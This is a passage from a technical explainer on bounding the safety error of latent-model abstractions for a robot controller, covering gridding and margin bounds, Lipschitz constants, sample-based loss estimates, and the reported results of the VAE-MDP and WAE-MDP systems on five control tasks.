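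These bounds can require very fine grids. On a platform 5 m long, with position as the only state variable, keeping the error within 0.0006 per step takes about 4 million cells with 5 cm of noise and about 100 million with 1 cm. The bound is loose because it multiplies the steepest slope by the length of the whole platform. Comparing the two normal distributions directly shows that about 66,000 cells would be enough for 5 cm of noise. *Efficiency through Uncertainty* (2019) keeps a range for each transition probability instead of a single number. On a two-dimensional process over two steps, its error was about a tenth of FAUST²'s at the same grid size.

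According to the survey *Automated Verification and Synthesis of Stochastic Hybrid Systems* (2021), the gridding error grows to infinity as the standard deviation of the noise goes to zero. The survey also gives a bound without this problem, but that bound requires a stable system, roughly one in which runs with the same inputs converge wherever they start.

The noise also has to exist in the real robot. Adding it only to the model leaves the robot's motion as sharp as before, and adding it to the motors makes falls more likely. Gridding starts from a known process, so its bounds cover the error from merging positions but not the error in dynamics estimated from logs.

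### A margin before the edge

A margin needs no noise. Let the model count the robot as fallen once it comes within a distance r of the edge. If the robot really falls while the model places it outside this strip, the prediction is wrong by at least r. By Markov's inequality, an error that averages W reaches r with probability at most W/r. For a single step, therefore,

P_real(fall) ≤ P_model(within r of the edge) + W/r.

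With W = 0.2 cm and r = 10 cm, the added term is 0.02. In the boundary example, the model's position of 0.999 now lies inside the strip, so the robot no longer counts as safe in the model.

The guarantee for a whole run depends on whether the error reaches r at any step. If the two runs are paired so that the average distance between them at each step is at most K times the previous distance plus Δ, Doob's maximal inequality bounds the chance that the error reaches r within 50 steps. This inequality limits how likely a non-negative quantity is to become large if it does not grow on average. The bound is 50Δ/r for K up to 1 and 1,164Δ/r for K = 1.1. The factor is still 50 for K = 0.9, although the position error at step 50 is only about 10Δ. An error made at step 20 shrinks over later steps, but the robot may already have fallen by then.

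For the platform robot, an allowance of 0.03 and a margin of 10 cm permit a one-step error of 0.06 mm if K is 1, and 0.0026 mm if K is 1.1. The permitted error grows in proportion to the margin. But the shield must now keep the probability of entering the strip to at most 0.02, so the robot loses the use of part of the platform. The distances are also measured in the latent space, where a margin of 10 cm corresponds to 10 cm on the platform only if the encoder preserves position.

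As with bisimulation metrics, the paired runs are usually in slightly different latent states, and the shield may block an action in one that it allows in the other. If the shield looks only at the current latent state, another remedy is to use a margin and allow an action only if the shield would allow it in every latent state within r of the current one. This restricts the robot even more.

### Discrete latent states

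When discrete latent states are all at distance 1 from one another, the Wasserstein distance equals total variation, and the bound becomes that of Hα. The Lipschitz conditions then hold automatically. No two distributions are more than 1 apart, so K_P is at most 1 and γK_P is below 1 for every discount factor. A probability cannot change by more than 1, so K_V is at most 1 as well. Delgrange and colleagues add that, for a given latent policy, a program can compute the best constants for the model's rewards and transitions in polynomial time.

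If the encoder preserves the label "fallen", it now maps 0.999 and 1.001 in the boundary example to different latent states. The measured error therefore rises to 1, although the model is as wrong as before.

Using cells brings back the strictness that made total variation unsuitable. With cells 10 cm wide, a prediction of 49.9 cm for a robot that stops at 50.1 cm falls in the wrong cell and counts as completely wrong. If predictions are always off by 1 mm and the robot's positions are spread evenly, about one step in a hundred ends in the wrong cell, which adds up to 0.5 over 50 steps. A 10 cm margin also gives 0.5 for this error when K is 1. Narrower cells would put more predictions in the wrong cell because there are more boundaries to cross, but wider cells would merge positions with different risks.

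### Constants from physics and from network design

For a continuous latent space, someone has to supply the Lipschitz constants. The DeepMDP bound needs them only for the latent model, which one can inspect. If the model consists of known equations of motion, differentiating them gives a constant. For neural networks, Asadi and colleagues list the constants of common operations. Adding a bias or replacing negative numbers by zero has a constant of 1, and the constant for multiplying by a matrix is determined by the matrix's entries. The constant of the whole network is at most the product of its layers' constants. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026), a survey, gives the same upper bound for standard networks.

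This bound always holds but can be far too high. If one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse, together they change nothing, so their combined constant is 1, but the product of their separate constants is 4. With K = 4, any growth factor over 50 steps would be too large to be useful.

Newer architectures build tighter limits into the network. *Goal-Conditioned Neural ODEs with Guaranteed Safety and Stability* (2026) plans robot motions with a network type called BiLipNet, which has certified limits on how much it can stretch or shrink distances. Training adjusts both limits, and the paper describes them as the tightest its authors know of. The limit on shrinking means that two different inputs can never receive the same output. An encoder with this property would give a fallen robot and a standing one different outputs whenever their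 inputs differ, but it could not reduce the robot's states to 200.

Penalties during training are weaker. The gradient penalty that Gelada and colleagues used in their experiments discourages steep slopes at the points where training evaluates it, but does not bound the slope elsewhere. Forcing the Lipschitz constant K too low also raises the model's one-step error, because a model that is too smooth cannot reproduce real motion. Asadi and colleagues trained models of two standard control tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and swinging up a pendulum, with different limits on the network's weights. The agents that learned from these models did best at an intermediate limit.

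### Constants from samples

The real system's constant is harder to avoid than the DeepMDP bound suggests, because L_P is an error over all states and the logs contain only some of them. If the error at a logged state is e, then at a distance x from it the error can be as large as

e + (K_real + K_model) · x.

If both constants equal 1 and the logged states are 1 cm away, an error of 2 cm is possible, far above the 0.06 mm that the margin permits. The distance x must be measured between real states. A wet floor and a dry floor at the same position can share a latent state and still lead to different outcomes, so no finite K_real would exist if x were measured between latent states.

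K_real can be estimated from data as the largest ratio of output distance to input distance over all pairs of samples. Without measurement noise, this estimate never exceeds the true constant, and it is usually lower. For example, a groove 1 cm wide across the platform might catch a wheel and turn the robot. Samples logged every 10 cm may all fall outside the groove and give a ratio of 1. But if two robots start half a centimetre apart and only one hits the groove, they may end up 20 cm apart, a ratio of 40. Impacts and sticking friction can also make motion discontinuous, in which case no finite Lipschitz constant exists.

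*A Proof of the Convergence a Lipschitz Upper Confidence Bound* (2026) states that sampled data cannot provide an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant unless they cover every point, because the constant is a maximum over the whole space. The data can provide a lower confidence bound, which the paper proves converges to the true value. Lowering the confidence level makes this bound more likely to exceed the true constant, but does not guarantee that it will.

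Noisy measurements can also inflate the estimated slope. *Data-Driven Model Invalidation for Unknown Lipschitz Continuous Systems via Abstraction* (2020) corrects for bounded noise by subtracting twice the noise bound from the output distance and adding twice the noise bound to the input distance. With enough data, the estimate is close to the true constant with high probability, but the amount needed depends heavily on the number of dimensions. For samples drawn uniformly at random, *Safe Approximate Dynamic Programming Via Kernelized Lipschitz Estimation* (2019) gives an upper bound of 3 · exp(−nκδ^(2m−1)) on the probability that the estimate misses the constant by more than a tolerance δ, where n is the number of samples, m the number of dimensions and κ a constant that depends on m. At a tolerance of 0.1, going from two dimensions to six multiplies the required number of samples by a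 hundred million, before accounting for any change in κ. This is the worst case, in which the steepest slope occurs at a single point, but a narrow hazard beside an edge is close to this case.

Recent safety methods obtain Lipschitz constants in different ways. The filter in *MPC-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning and Lipschitz-Based Filtering for Structured Nonlinear Systems* (2025) estimates them at every step by slightly changing each state variable and measuring how much the predicted next state changes. These constants hold only near the current state, and the paper leaves global ones to future work. *Data-Driven Safety Certificates of Infinite Networks with Unknown Models and Interconnection Topologies* (2025) estimates its constants from data and uses them to set a margin for unseen states, so its correctness guarantee depends on the accuracy of those estimates. *Learning Control Barrier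 Functions with Deterministic Safety Guarantees* (2025) assumes a known constant, which may be too high but not too low, and justifies this by noting that estimators exist. However, those estimators err on the low side. An operator who relies on a sampled constant should therefore raise it by a safety factor and list the result among the claim's assumptions, next to label preservation.

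## Estimating the abstraction error from samples

Discrete latent states remove the need for a Lipschitz constant, but not the need to measure the one-step error e(s, a). This error is a distance between the model's predicted distribution over the next latent state and the robot's actual distribution from the real state s. The prediction can be read from the model, but the actual distribution is unknown, and the logs contain very little information about it. Position and speed are continuous, so the robot never returns to exactly the same state, and each logged state has only one successor, which is too little to estimate a distribution.

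### Scoring the model on single successors

The transition loss L_P, here the average of e(s, a) over the states and actions that a policy visits, is an easier target than the error at any one state. Delgrange and colleagues estimate it by treating each observed successor as if it were the whole distribution. Suppose the robot moves from latent state z to z′ under action a. A distribution that puts probability 1 on z′ is at total variation distance 1 − P̄(z′ | z, a) from the model's prediction. The estimate is the average of this distance over T logged steps:

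L̂_P = (1/T) · Σ over t of [1 − P̄(φ(s_{t+1}) | φ(s_t), a_t)].

If the model gave the observed successor a probability of 0.99 in 99 steps and 0.01 in one step, the estimate would be 0.0198.

Using single outcomes in place of the true distribution can only raise the expected distance. Some outcomes make the model's probability of an event look too low, and others make it look too high. These errors would partly cancel if they were averaged first, but L̂_P converts each one to a distance before averaging, so they cannot cancel. The expected value of L̂_P is therefore an upper bound on L_P, so any bias is on the safe side.

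Delgrange and colleagues explain that estimating L_P itself would require many samples of the next state from the same state and action, but a running robot provides only one. Gelada and colleagues avoided this problem by assuming a deterministic system, in which each state and action has only one possible successor. In their later work on Wasserstein auto-encoded MDPs, Delgrange and colleagues add that this earlier approach gave users no confidence measure they could verify.

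The confidence measure of Delgrange and colleagues comes from Hoeffding's inequality. An average of T independent numbers between 0 and 1 misses its expected value by ε or more with probability at most 2 · exp(−2Tε²). They estimate the reward error from the same data, which doubles the chance that something goes wrong, so for a total failure probability of δ they need

T ≥ ln(4/δ) / (2ε²).

For 99% confidence and ε = 0.01, this is about 30,000 steps, regardless of the number of latent states or sensors. The platform robot needs slightly fewer. Its reward error is zero because labels are preserved, and only an underestimate is dangerous, so ln(1/δ) can replace ln(4/δ). But a run of 50 steps multiplies the sampling error by 50. If sampling error may account for at most 0.01 of the total allowance of 0.03, ε must be 0.0002, which requires about 58 million steps. Bernstein's inequality, which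 takes advantage of low variance, reduces this to about 2.2 million if slips with probability 0.01 are the only randomness.

### The floor under the score

More data reduces ε, but it does not close the gap between L_P and its upper bound. If q is the true distribution of the next latent state and p is the model's, the expected score is 1 − Σ q(z)p(z). For a perfect model q equals p, and the score is 1 − Σ p(z)², which is zero only if the outcome is certain:

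| What happens next | Score of a perfect model | Resulting bound on the added risk over 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Always the same outcome | 0 | 0 |
| A slip with probability 0.0003 | 0.0006 | 0.03 |
| A slip with probability 0.01 | 0.0198 | 0.99 |
| A slip with probability 0.1 | 0.18 | 1 |
| A fair coin | 0.5 | 1 |
| Ten equally likely outcomes | 0.9 | 1 |

Even a perfect model uses up the operator's whole allowance once the probability of a slip reaches 0.0003 per step. Delgrange and colleagues acknowledge that the score is sensitive to randomness in the latent model and can include a residue that the true loss does not have.

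The score can also rank an inaccurate model above a perfect one. If the robot slips with probability 0.1, a perfect model scores 0.18, but a model in which the robot never slips scores 0.1. Both scores are valid upper bounds on the true errors, which are 0 and 0.1, but an engineer who chooses the lower score will choose the model that ignores slips. Delgrange and colleagues train their models by maximizing a likelihood, which doesn't reward this overconfidence, but they then choose among the trained models by weighing the measured losses against the reward earned. That choice can favour a model that leaves out rare events, which in a safety model are often the failures.

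### Two worlds with the same data

No calculation on the same latent log could remove the floor. Suppose the model gives the robot equal chances of drifting left and right when it moves forward, and the log shows each drift half the time. Two quite different environments could have produced this log.

In the random world, the robot drifts left with probability 0.5 from every real state, so the model is perfect. In the hidden-cause world, a parcel hangs from a hook on the robot and swings quickly from side to side. The robot always drifts towards whichever side the parcel is on, but the encoder leaves out the parcel's position. The outcome is therefore certain from every real state, while the model gives it a probability of 0.5.

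| | Random world | Hidden-cause world |
|---|---|---|
| True error at each real state | 0 | 0.5 |
| One-sample score | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Error found by counting latent transitions | 0 | 0 |

Counting means comparing how often each latent transition occurs in the log with the model's probability for it. Starre, Loog and Oliehoek (2022) explain in *An Analysis of Abstracted Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* that such counts estimate an average transition probability over all the real states that share a latent state, weighted by how often the robot acted from each. In the hidden-cause world that average is 0.5, but no real state has that transition probability.

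Any estimate computed from the latent log alone is the same in both worlds, so it must be at least 0.5 to never fall below the true error. The same reasoning works for any distribution q of logged successors, because a hidden cause could always determine every outcome in advance. The true average error would then be exactly 1 − Σ q(z)p(z). With enough data, the one-sample score is therefore the smallest upper bound on L_P that can be justified from latent transitions alone.

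Logging the full real state isn't enough by itself. Since no state recurs, the drift could in principle depend on the last decimal places of the parcel's position, and we couldn't tell from the log.

### When a hidden cause changes the risk of a run

The two worlds can have the same risk of a fall even though they differ in L_P. If the parcel swings so fast that its side at one step is unrelated to its side at the next, the drifts are independent fair coin tosses, as in the model. An agent that sees only latent states then faces the same risk as in the model, so a bound based on an error of 0.5 per step overstates the risk.

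Suppose somebody straps the parcel to one side, chosen at random, and it stays there for the whole run. Counted over many runs, half the drifts still go each way. If five drifts to the right take the robot over the edge, the model gives a probability of 1/32, or about 0.03, that the robot falls within the first five steps, but the real probability is 0.5. The gap is this large because the dropped detail persists through the run, so errors that would have cancelled over several steps all point in the same direction.

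A detail that changes at every step can still matter to an agent that sees it. An agent with a camera could wait until the swinging parcel is on the right before each step forward, and the robot would then be certain to fall within five steps forward. The operator's claim covers agents that read the camera directly, so the error of 0.5 is real in both versions of the hidden-cause world.

Dividing continuous motion into cells creates a persistent hidden cause even in a simple system. Delgrange and colleagues observe that when a deterministic move starts and ends in the same latent state, the latent model represents it as randomness. Suppose the robot drives 2 cm per step towards the edge, through cells 10 cm wide. It enters a new cell on one step in five, so counting gives a crossing probability of 0.2. If the edge is at the fifth boundary, the real robot always reaches it within 25 steps.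 In the model, crossings on different steps are independent, so the probability of at least five in 25 steps is only 0.58. Counting shows no error, whereas the one-sample score is 0.32, which is exactly the true average error because the motion is deterministic.

### Evidence that separates the two worlds

The most direct way to tell the two worlds apart is to use a simulator that can return to the same state. One sets the simulated robot to state s, takes action a, records the next latent state, and repeats. The outcomes vary in the random world and are always the same in the hidden-cause world. The floor shrinks only gradually as draws are added, because a limited number of draws from a fair coin rarely splits evenly. With m draws per state, the average distance for a perfect model of the coin is about 0.4/√m, which is 0.04 for 100 draws. Reducing it to 0.0006 takes about 440,000 draws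 from every tested state.

Two draws per state are enough to remove the floor if one estimates the squared error instead. Let z₁ and z₂ be independent successors of the same state and action, and compute

1[z₁ = z₂] − P̄(z₁) − P̄(z₂) + Σ P̄(z)²,

where the first term is 1 if the successors agree and 0 otherwise. The expected value of this expression is Σ (q(z) − p(z))². In the random world the two draws agree half the time and the average is 0. In the hidden-cause world they always agree and the average is 0.5. With k possible next states, the total variation distance is at most half the square root of k times this sum, which gives 0.5 for the hidden-cause world, the correct value.

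However, squaring makes small errors very hard to measure. Distinguishing an error of 0.0006 from zero for a slip probability of 0.01 would take about four billion pairs. Any result also applies only to the simulator, so somebody must show separately that the simulator behaves like the robot.

Smoothness can replace resetting if the log records the parcel's position. Suppose engineers know that the drift probability changes by at most 0.05 for each centimetre the parcel moves. Steps with almost the same parcel position have almost the same outcome distribution, so their successors can be used as repeated draws. To keep the resulting error within 0.0006, the positions in a group may differ by at most 0.12 mm. A parcel that swings across 40 cm therefore requires more than 3,000 groups, and every further variable that the encoder drops multiplies that number. The 0.05 bound must also come from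 outside the data, because sample estimates of such constants tend to be too low.

Even without a known constant, we can use the full log to detect an error by training a second program. From the full real state, this program picks a set A(s) of next latent states to which it assigns a higher probability than the model does. We then compare, on fresh data, how often the robot lands in the chosen set with the probability that the model gave that set. The expected difference cannot exceed L_P, so the result is a lower bound on L_P with no floor. In the hidden-cause world, the robot always lands on the side where the parcel hangs, while the model gives that side a probability of 0.5, so the lower bound is 0.5. This equals the one-sample score, so L_P must be 0.5. In the random world, no program finds a useful pattern, but this does not rule out a hidden cause, so L_P could still be anywhere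 from 0 to 0.5.

Persistent details can also be detected in the latent log by looking at more than one transition at a time. Starre and colleagues give a small example. Two real states, 1 and 2, share the latent state A. The system moves to B with probability 0.6 from state 1 and 0.4 from state 2, and otherwise moves to C. B always leads back to state 1, and C always leads back to state 2. In the long run half the moves out of A go to B, so a model fitted by counting gives B a probability of 0.5. When the moves are sorted by the latent state before A, however, the frequency of B is 0.6 after B and 0.4 after C, so the model's true error is 0.1. A few hundred visits are enough to see this, whereas the one-sample score would stay near 0.5 however many visits were recorded.

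A test on histories is the right test for an agent that sees only latent states, because a detail that leaves no trace in the latent history cannot change the risk of its runs. But the number of histories grows quickly with their length. With 200 latent states there are 40,000 sequences of two states and 8 million of three, and most of them will never appear in a log. Tyre wear that starts to matter after 30 steps could escape any practical test of this kind. For an agent with a camera, passing the test provides no reassurance, because the agent can act on details that the latent history does not contain.

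### Dependence between samples

Hoeffding's inequality requires independent samples, and successive steps of one run are not independent. For example, a robot near the edge at one step is probably still near it at the next. In their appendix, Delgrange and colleagues assume that the system is ergodic, which roughly means that it settles into the same long-run distribution over states wherever it starts. They then treat each logged transition as an independent draw from that distribution "in the limit". But they use their formula to guarantee a certain accuracy after a finite number of steps, and a statement about the limit does not justify that guarantee.

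The shortfall can be large when conditions change slowly. Suppose the expected score is 0.01 on a dry floor and 0.21 on a wet one, and the floor is wet on one day in ten. The true average is 0.03. An engineer logs 30,000 steps in a single week, which by the formula puts the estimate within 0.01 of the truth with 99% confidence. But the probability that all seven days were dry is 0.9^7, or about 0.48, and in that case the estimate is about 0.01. If the weather on different days were independent, each day could count as one sample, but collecting 30,000 samples would then take more than 80 years. Logging wet and dry days separately and bounding the error on each takes much less time.

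Part of the argument still holds if Azuma's inequality replaces Hoeffding's. The difference between the score at each step and its expected value given the real state and action at that step is zero on average, whatever happened earlier in the run. These differences therefore form a martingale difference sequence, and Azuma's inequality bounds their sum much as Hoeffding's bounds a sum of independent terms. The average score over a long enough run is therefore still a reliable upper bound on the average error over the states that the robot visited in that run. This bound may not hold for later runs, because the robot may visit different states.

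Successive moves out of the same latent state can also depend on each other, because merging states breaks the Markov property. In the example of Starre and colleagues, a system that starts in state 1 moves from A to B with probability 0.6 on its first visit to A and 0.52 on its second. If these moves were independent, both would happen with probability 0.6 × 0.52 = 0.312. The actual probability is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, because a first move to B sends the system back to state 1. Most guarantees for learning a model from experience assume independent samples, so they do not apply to latent states.

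Starre and colleagues repair the bound on counts with Azuma's inequality. For a fixed number N of visits to a latent state and action, and k latent states in total, the counted frequencies differ from the visit-weighted average by at most ε with probability at least

1 − 2^k · exp(−Nε²/8).

Here ε bounds the sum of the absolute differences, which is twice the total variation distance. A sharper form of Azuma's inequality, which uses the range of each martingale difference instead of its largest absolute value, reduces the 8 in this bound to 2. The bound then requires a quarter as many samples, the same number as the corresponding bound for independent samples.

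They use the repaired bound to prove that R-MAX, an algorithm that explores until it has enough samples of every state and action, still learns efficiently from latent states. Their theorem assumes a limit on how far the transition probabilities of merged states may differ. The operator cannot make that assumption, because this difference is a large part of what the operator is trying to measure.

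### Test data must be fresh

Any of these estimates can be far too low if it is computed on data used to build the model. An encoder with enough latent states could give every logged state its own code. The model would then predict each logged successor with probability 1, so its estimated error on the log would be 0, but its predictions for a new run would be worthless. An encoder limited to 200 latent states cannot memorize this much, but training still fits it to noise in the log. Neither Hoeffding's nor Azuma's inequality applies when the estimate reuses this data, because both require the model to be fixed before the test data arrives.

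Choosing among models creates a milder version of the same problem. An engineer who scores 100 saved versions of a model on one test set and keeps the best will tend to pick one whose score was partly luck. The simplest remedy is to evaluate the chosen version on a new test set. Alternatively, the engineer can divide the allowed failure probability δ by 100, so that all 100 estimates hold at once. With the formula of Delgrange and colleagues and 99% confidence, this raises the number of samples needed by about 77%.

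The test must also use the encoder that the robot will run. In their work on Wasserstein auto-encoded MDPs, Delgrange and colleagues note that their earlier method learns an encoder that chooses latent states at random. To obtain the guarantees, someone must make this encoder deterministic, or even rebuild it from data, before deployment. A score for the random encoder would not apply to the deterministic one. A score would also stop applying after a software update that changes how the camera image reaches the encoder.

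### Average error and worst-case error

The strongest form of the operator's claim, which covers every compliant policy, relied on the worst-case error α, with a limit of 0.0006. As a first step towards α, one might try to learn the outcome distribution of every latent state and action to that accuracy. The bound for independent samples shows that k possible outcomes require at most

N = (k · ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2α²)

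samples, so the number grows in proportion to k/α². For α = 0.0006 and 99% confidence, the totals are:

| Possible next latent states | Samples for one state and action |
|---|---|
| 2 | 8.3 million |
| 10 | 16 million |
| 200 | 199 million |

The order of magnitude of the sample size is hard to reduce when outcomes are as uncertain as a coin toss. After N tosses, the observed frequency of heads has a standard deviation of 0.5/√N, which only falls to 0.0006 after about 700,000 tosses. Rare events need fewer samples. If the only uncertainty is a slip with probability 0.01, Bernstein's inequality gives about 260,000 samples to rule out an underestimate of more than 0.0006.

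These numbers multiply for a complete model. With 200 latent states, four actions, ten possible outcomes for each state-action pair and 99% confidence that all the estimates hold at once, the total is about 20 billion steps. A robot that takes one step per second would need more than 600 years, even if it could divide its time equally among the state-action pairs.

Those 600 years of data would still not determine α, because they would only determine the visit-weighted average for each latent state, and α is the largest error at any real state. Suppose one visit in a million is to a patch of oil where a slip is certain. The error there is close to 1, but the oil changes the counted frequencies by only 0.000001. For this reason, Delgrange and colleagues regard worst-case losses as interesting in theory but often infeasible to measure, and they work with averages.

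As with the DeepMDP bound, the average error can be small even if the error in a rarely visited place is much larger. With L_P = 0.0006 and 1% of visits near the edge, the average error there could be 0.06. Delgrange and colleagues prove a related bound on the difference in discounted fall probability between two real states with the same latent state. This bound grows with the reciprocal of how often the robot visits each state. For γ = 0.98, L_P = 0.0006 and two states that each receive one visit in a thousand, it is about 59. In a continuous system every exact state has visit probability zero, so the bound has no finite value.

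For a single policy, bounding the average error can be enough. By the coupling argument, the added risk is at most the expected sum of the one-step errors along real runs, so an average error of 0.0006 per step over a run keeps the added risk within 0.03, however unevenly the errors are spread. Samples can bound that average if they come from runs of the same policy.

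## Latent models trained with an error bound, and what their numbers show

Two systems by Delgrange and colleagues, VAE-MDP and WAE-MDP, produce such an average for one policy. Both start from a policy already learned by ordinary reinforcement learning. They use runs of that policy to learn an encoder, a discrete latent model and a distilled policy, which imitates the original but takes only latent states as input. They then estimate the transition loss L_P from runs of the distilled policy in the real system. VAE-MDP trains by maximising a likelihood, and WAE-MDP by minimising a Wasserstein distance.

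### Training by likelihood

VAE-MDP is a variational auto-encoder, in which one neural network compresses data into a code and another tries to rebuild the data from the code. Ideally, training would find the latent model that gives the recorded runs the highest probability. Computing that probability means summing over every sequence of latent states that could have produced a run, which takes far too long. Delgrange and colleagues therefore maximise a lower bound on its logarithm, which amounts to minimising the sum of two costs:

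- the distortion, which measures how badly the networks rebuild states, actions and rewards from the latent codes;
- the rate, which measures how far the latent model's prediction is from the code that the encoder gives the real next state.

The rate is a Kullback–Leibler divergence used as a proxy for L_P. By Pinsker's inequality, a small rate implies a small total variation distance, so lowering the rate tends to lower the distance. Training gives no guarantee, so the bound has to come from a separate measurement afterwards.

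Each latent state is a string of bits. The encoder computes some of the bits and copies the labels into the others, which preserves the labels by construction. In CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, a latent state has nine bits. Three of them record whether the cart's position is unsafe, whether the pole's angle is unsafe and whether the episode has just ended. The other six bits provide 64 codes for all the safe states in which the agent still has a decision to make. A real state has four continuous variables, so if the encoder divided each variable into the same number of intervals, 64 codes would allow fewer than three intervals per variable.

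During training, the encoder often uses fewer codes than are available. If it gives every state the same code, the next code is trivial to predict and the rate is almost zero. The distortion is then high, but training can get stuck there, a failure known as posterior collapse. In CartPole, the encoder ended up using only two latent states when training drew stored transitions uniformly at random. Delgrange and colleagues prevent this by rewarding the encoder for using many codes, slowly increasing the rate's weight from zero, and replaying transitions from rarely used latent states more often.

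A low loss does not rule out collapse. Suppose an encoder for the platform robot keeps only the label, so the latent states are "standing" and "fallen", and the distilled policy falls with probability 0.0004 per step. A latent model with that fall probability has an estimated loss of about 0.0008, far below what either system achieved on any real task. It also gives roughly the right risk of falling for that one policy, 0.02 over 50 steps. But a shield cannot use the model, because it does not distinguish the middle of the platform from the edge.

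### From the loss to a bound

The theorem behind both systems concerns g, the average bisimulation distance between a real state and its latent state over the states that the distilled policy visits in the long run. Since the labels agree, the distance at each state is γ times the Wasserstein distance between the real next state and the model's next latent state.

Splitting that distance at the encoded real next state, as in the DeepMDP bound, leaves one part that averages g and another that averages at most L_P. Hence g ≤ γ(g + L_P), which gives

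g ≤ γL_P / (1 − γ).

The same expression bounds the average gap in the discounted probability of reaching a failure. For γ = 0.99, the bound is 99 times the loss.

Delgrange and colleagues trained VAE-MDP models on five control tasks, and for most of them the measured loss ended between 0.2 and 0.6. Their inequality bounds the average label-based bisimulation distance by the loss times γ/(1 − γ), so with γ = 0.99, a loss of 0.2 gives a bound of 19.8. They write that the loss values themselves bound the average bisimulation distance and the difference in value, but for the label-based distance, the inequality supports this only when γ is at most 0.5.

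### Training by optimal transport

WAE-MDP puts the transition loss itself into the training objective. A recorded transition consists of a state, an action, a reward and a next state, and the distance between two transitions is the sum of the distances between these parts. Delgrange and colleagues look for the latent model and distilled policy whose transitions are closest, in Wasserstein distance, to those the original policy produces in the real system. Computing this distance means finding the way to turn one distribution into the other that moves probability the least total distance, a problem known as optimal transport.

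Computing this distance directly would mean searching over all couplings. An existing result on Wasserstein auto-encoders replaces that search with one over encoders, and the objective becomes

reconstruction error + L_R + β · (W_steady + L_P),

where L_R is the error in the reward and β is a weight. The two terms in brackets are regularisers, which push training towards a model with the desired properties. L_P, the transition regulariser, makes the model predict single steps well, but training averages it over the original policy's runs, whereas the final bound needs an average over the distilled policy's runs.

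The steady-state regulariser, W_steady, is meant to close that gap. It compares two distributions of latent transitions. The first comes from running the original policy in the real system and having the latent model predict a single step from each encoded state. The second comes from running the latent model by itself under the distilled policy. If the two match, the distilled policy visits each latent state in the model as often as the original policy visits the corresponding real states. Without this term, the original policy would have to run alongside the model and supply the actions, which would make ordinary model checking impossible.

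Two further networks estimate these Wasserstein distances during training. Each is trained to represent a function, with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, whose average differs as much as possible between two distributions. The largest possible difference is the Wasserstein distance, so a network that falls short of this maximum underestimates the distance, and a safety argument cannot rely on an underestimate. The losses that Delgrange and colleagues report come instead from the one-sample estimate of VAE-MDP, which errs by overestimating.

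WAE-MDP also corrects a flaw in how VAE-MDP predicts the bits of the next latent state. VAE-MDP predicts each bit independently of the others. Delgrange and colleagues give an example with three bits, where the codes are 000 for the start, 100 for the goal, and 010 and 011 for two unsafe states. The system moves from the start to the goal with probability 1/2 and to each unsafe state with probability 1/4. The best independent prediction sets the three bits to 1 with probabilities 1/2, 1/2 and 1/4. Each of these is correct by itself, but together they imply:

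| Next code | True probability | With independent bits |
|---|---|---|
| 000, start | 0 | 3/16 |
| 100, goal | 1/2 | 3/16 |
| 010, unsafe | 1/4 | 3/16 |
| 011, unsafe | 1/4 | 1/16 |
| Codes that match no state | 0 | 6/16 |

The total variation distance is 9/16, although each bit has the right probability. On the platform, this kind of error could lead the model to underestimate a danger. If the robot's next state is either "near the edge and fast" or "far from the edge and slow", each with probability 1/2, independent bits give the dangerous combination a probability of only 1/4. WAE-MDP predicts the bits in order, conditioning each on those before it, so it can represent any distribution over codes.

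WAE-MDP distilled policies up to ten times faster than VAE-MDP, and Delgrange and colleagues observed no collapse. The loss improved less. When the distilled policies performed about equally well, WAE-MDP's loss was similar to VAE-MDP's or lower. Policies that react strongly to noise, such as those for simulated robots, remained laborious to distil.

### The losses on five control tasks

The WAE-MDP paper reports results for one selected model per task. The failure value is the discounted probability, computed exactly in the latent model, that the distilled policy fails before the episode ends. The last column is the measured loss multiplied by 99, which gives the bound at γ = 0.99, the discount factor Delgrange and colleagues used for the failure values.

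| Task | Failure | Latent states | Measured loss | Verified failure value | Bound on the average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | Cart or pole leaves its safe range | 512 | 0.3996 | 0.0317 | 39.6 |
| MountainCar | Car does not reach the goal | 1,024 | 0.3823 | 0 | 37.8 |
| Acrobot | Two-link arm does not reach the goal | 8,192 | 0.6495 | 0.0022 | 64.3 |
| LunarLander | Craft does not land safely | 16,384 | 0.1314 | 0.0702 | 13.0 |
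| Pendulum | Pendulum ends outside its safe range | 8,192 | 0.5395 | 0.0348 | 53.4 |

Two probabilities cannot differ by more than 1, so none of these bounds constrains the real failure probability. A bound of 0.05 would require a loss of about 0.0005. LunarLander's loss is 260 times that, and CartPole's is 790 times.

A smaller discount factor γ makes the bounds informative, but only for very short runs. The bound falls below 1 when γ is below 1/(1 + L_P), which is 0.88 for LunarLander and 0.71 for CartPole. If a run stops with probability 1 − γ before each step, these values give average lengths of 7.6 and 2.5 steps.

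The failure values also need careful interpretation, because discounting gives less weight to failures that come late. In the standard version of Acrobot, an unsuccessful episode lasts 500 steps. With a discount factor of 0.99, a policy that failed every time would therefore have a discounted failure value of only about 0.0066 (0.99^500) in the real task. The verified value of 0.0022 is a third of that.

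### What can be said for the models

A model with a vacuous bound may still be accurate, because the one-sample estimate can exceed the true loss. But for LunarLander to meet a bound of 0.05, more than 99.6% of the measured loss would have to be overestimation.

This excess is very small on most of these tasks. The standard versions of CartPole, MountainCar, Acrobot and Pendulum are deterministic except for the restarts between episodes, and the one-sample estimate has no excess in a deterministic system. The losses between 0.38 and 0.65 on these four tasks are therefore close to the true averages. LunarLander's engines have some built-in randomness, so its true loss may be lower than 0.13.

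Even an accurate loss can greatly overstate the gap in risk. With so few codes, the model cannot predict exactly when a steadily rolling cart will cross from one latent state to the next. Each crossing adds to the loss, but being one step early or late may hardly affect whether the pole falls. The bound does not account for this, just as the bound from the worst-case error α did not for the robot in the loading bay.

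The two papers present the losses partly as measures of confidence, a more modest use. Even if the bound is 1 or higher, an engineer can follow the loss during training, use it to compare models on the same task, and notice when distillation has failed.

The most direct evidence in the WAE-MDP paper is the difference between the return that the distilled policy earned in the real task and the return computed in the latent model. This difference fell during training, along with the losses. For the selected models it was:

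| Task | Difference in discounted return |
|---|---|
| CartPole | 3.71 |
| MountainCar | 2.84 |
| Acrobot | 2.22 |
| LunarLander | 0.037 |
| Pendulum | 4.33 |

With rewards scaled to between −0.5 and 0.5, as in the theory, a discounted return at γ = 0.99 lies between −50 and 50. All five models predict the return to within 5% of that range, and LunarLander's model is within 0.04%. These errors are much smaller than the bounds suggest, and they are good evidence that the models capture what the distilled policies usually do.

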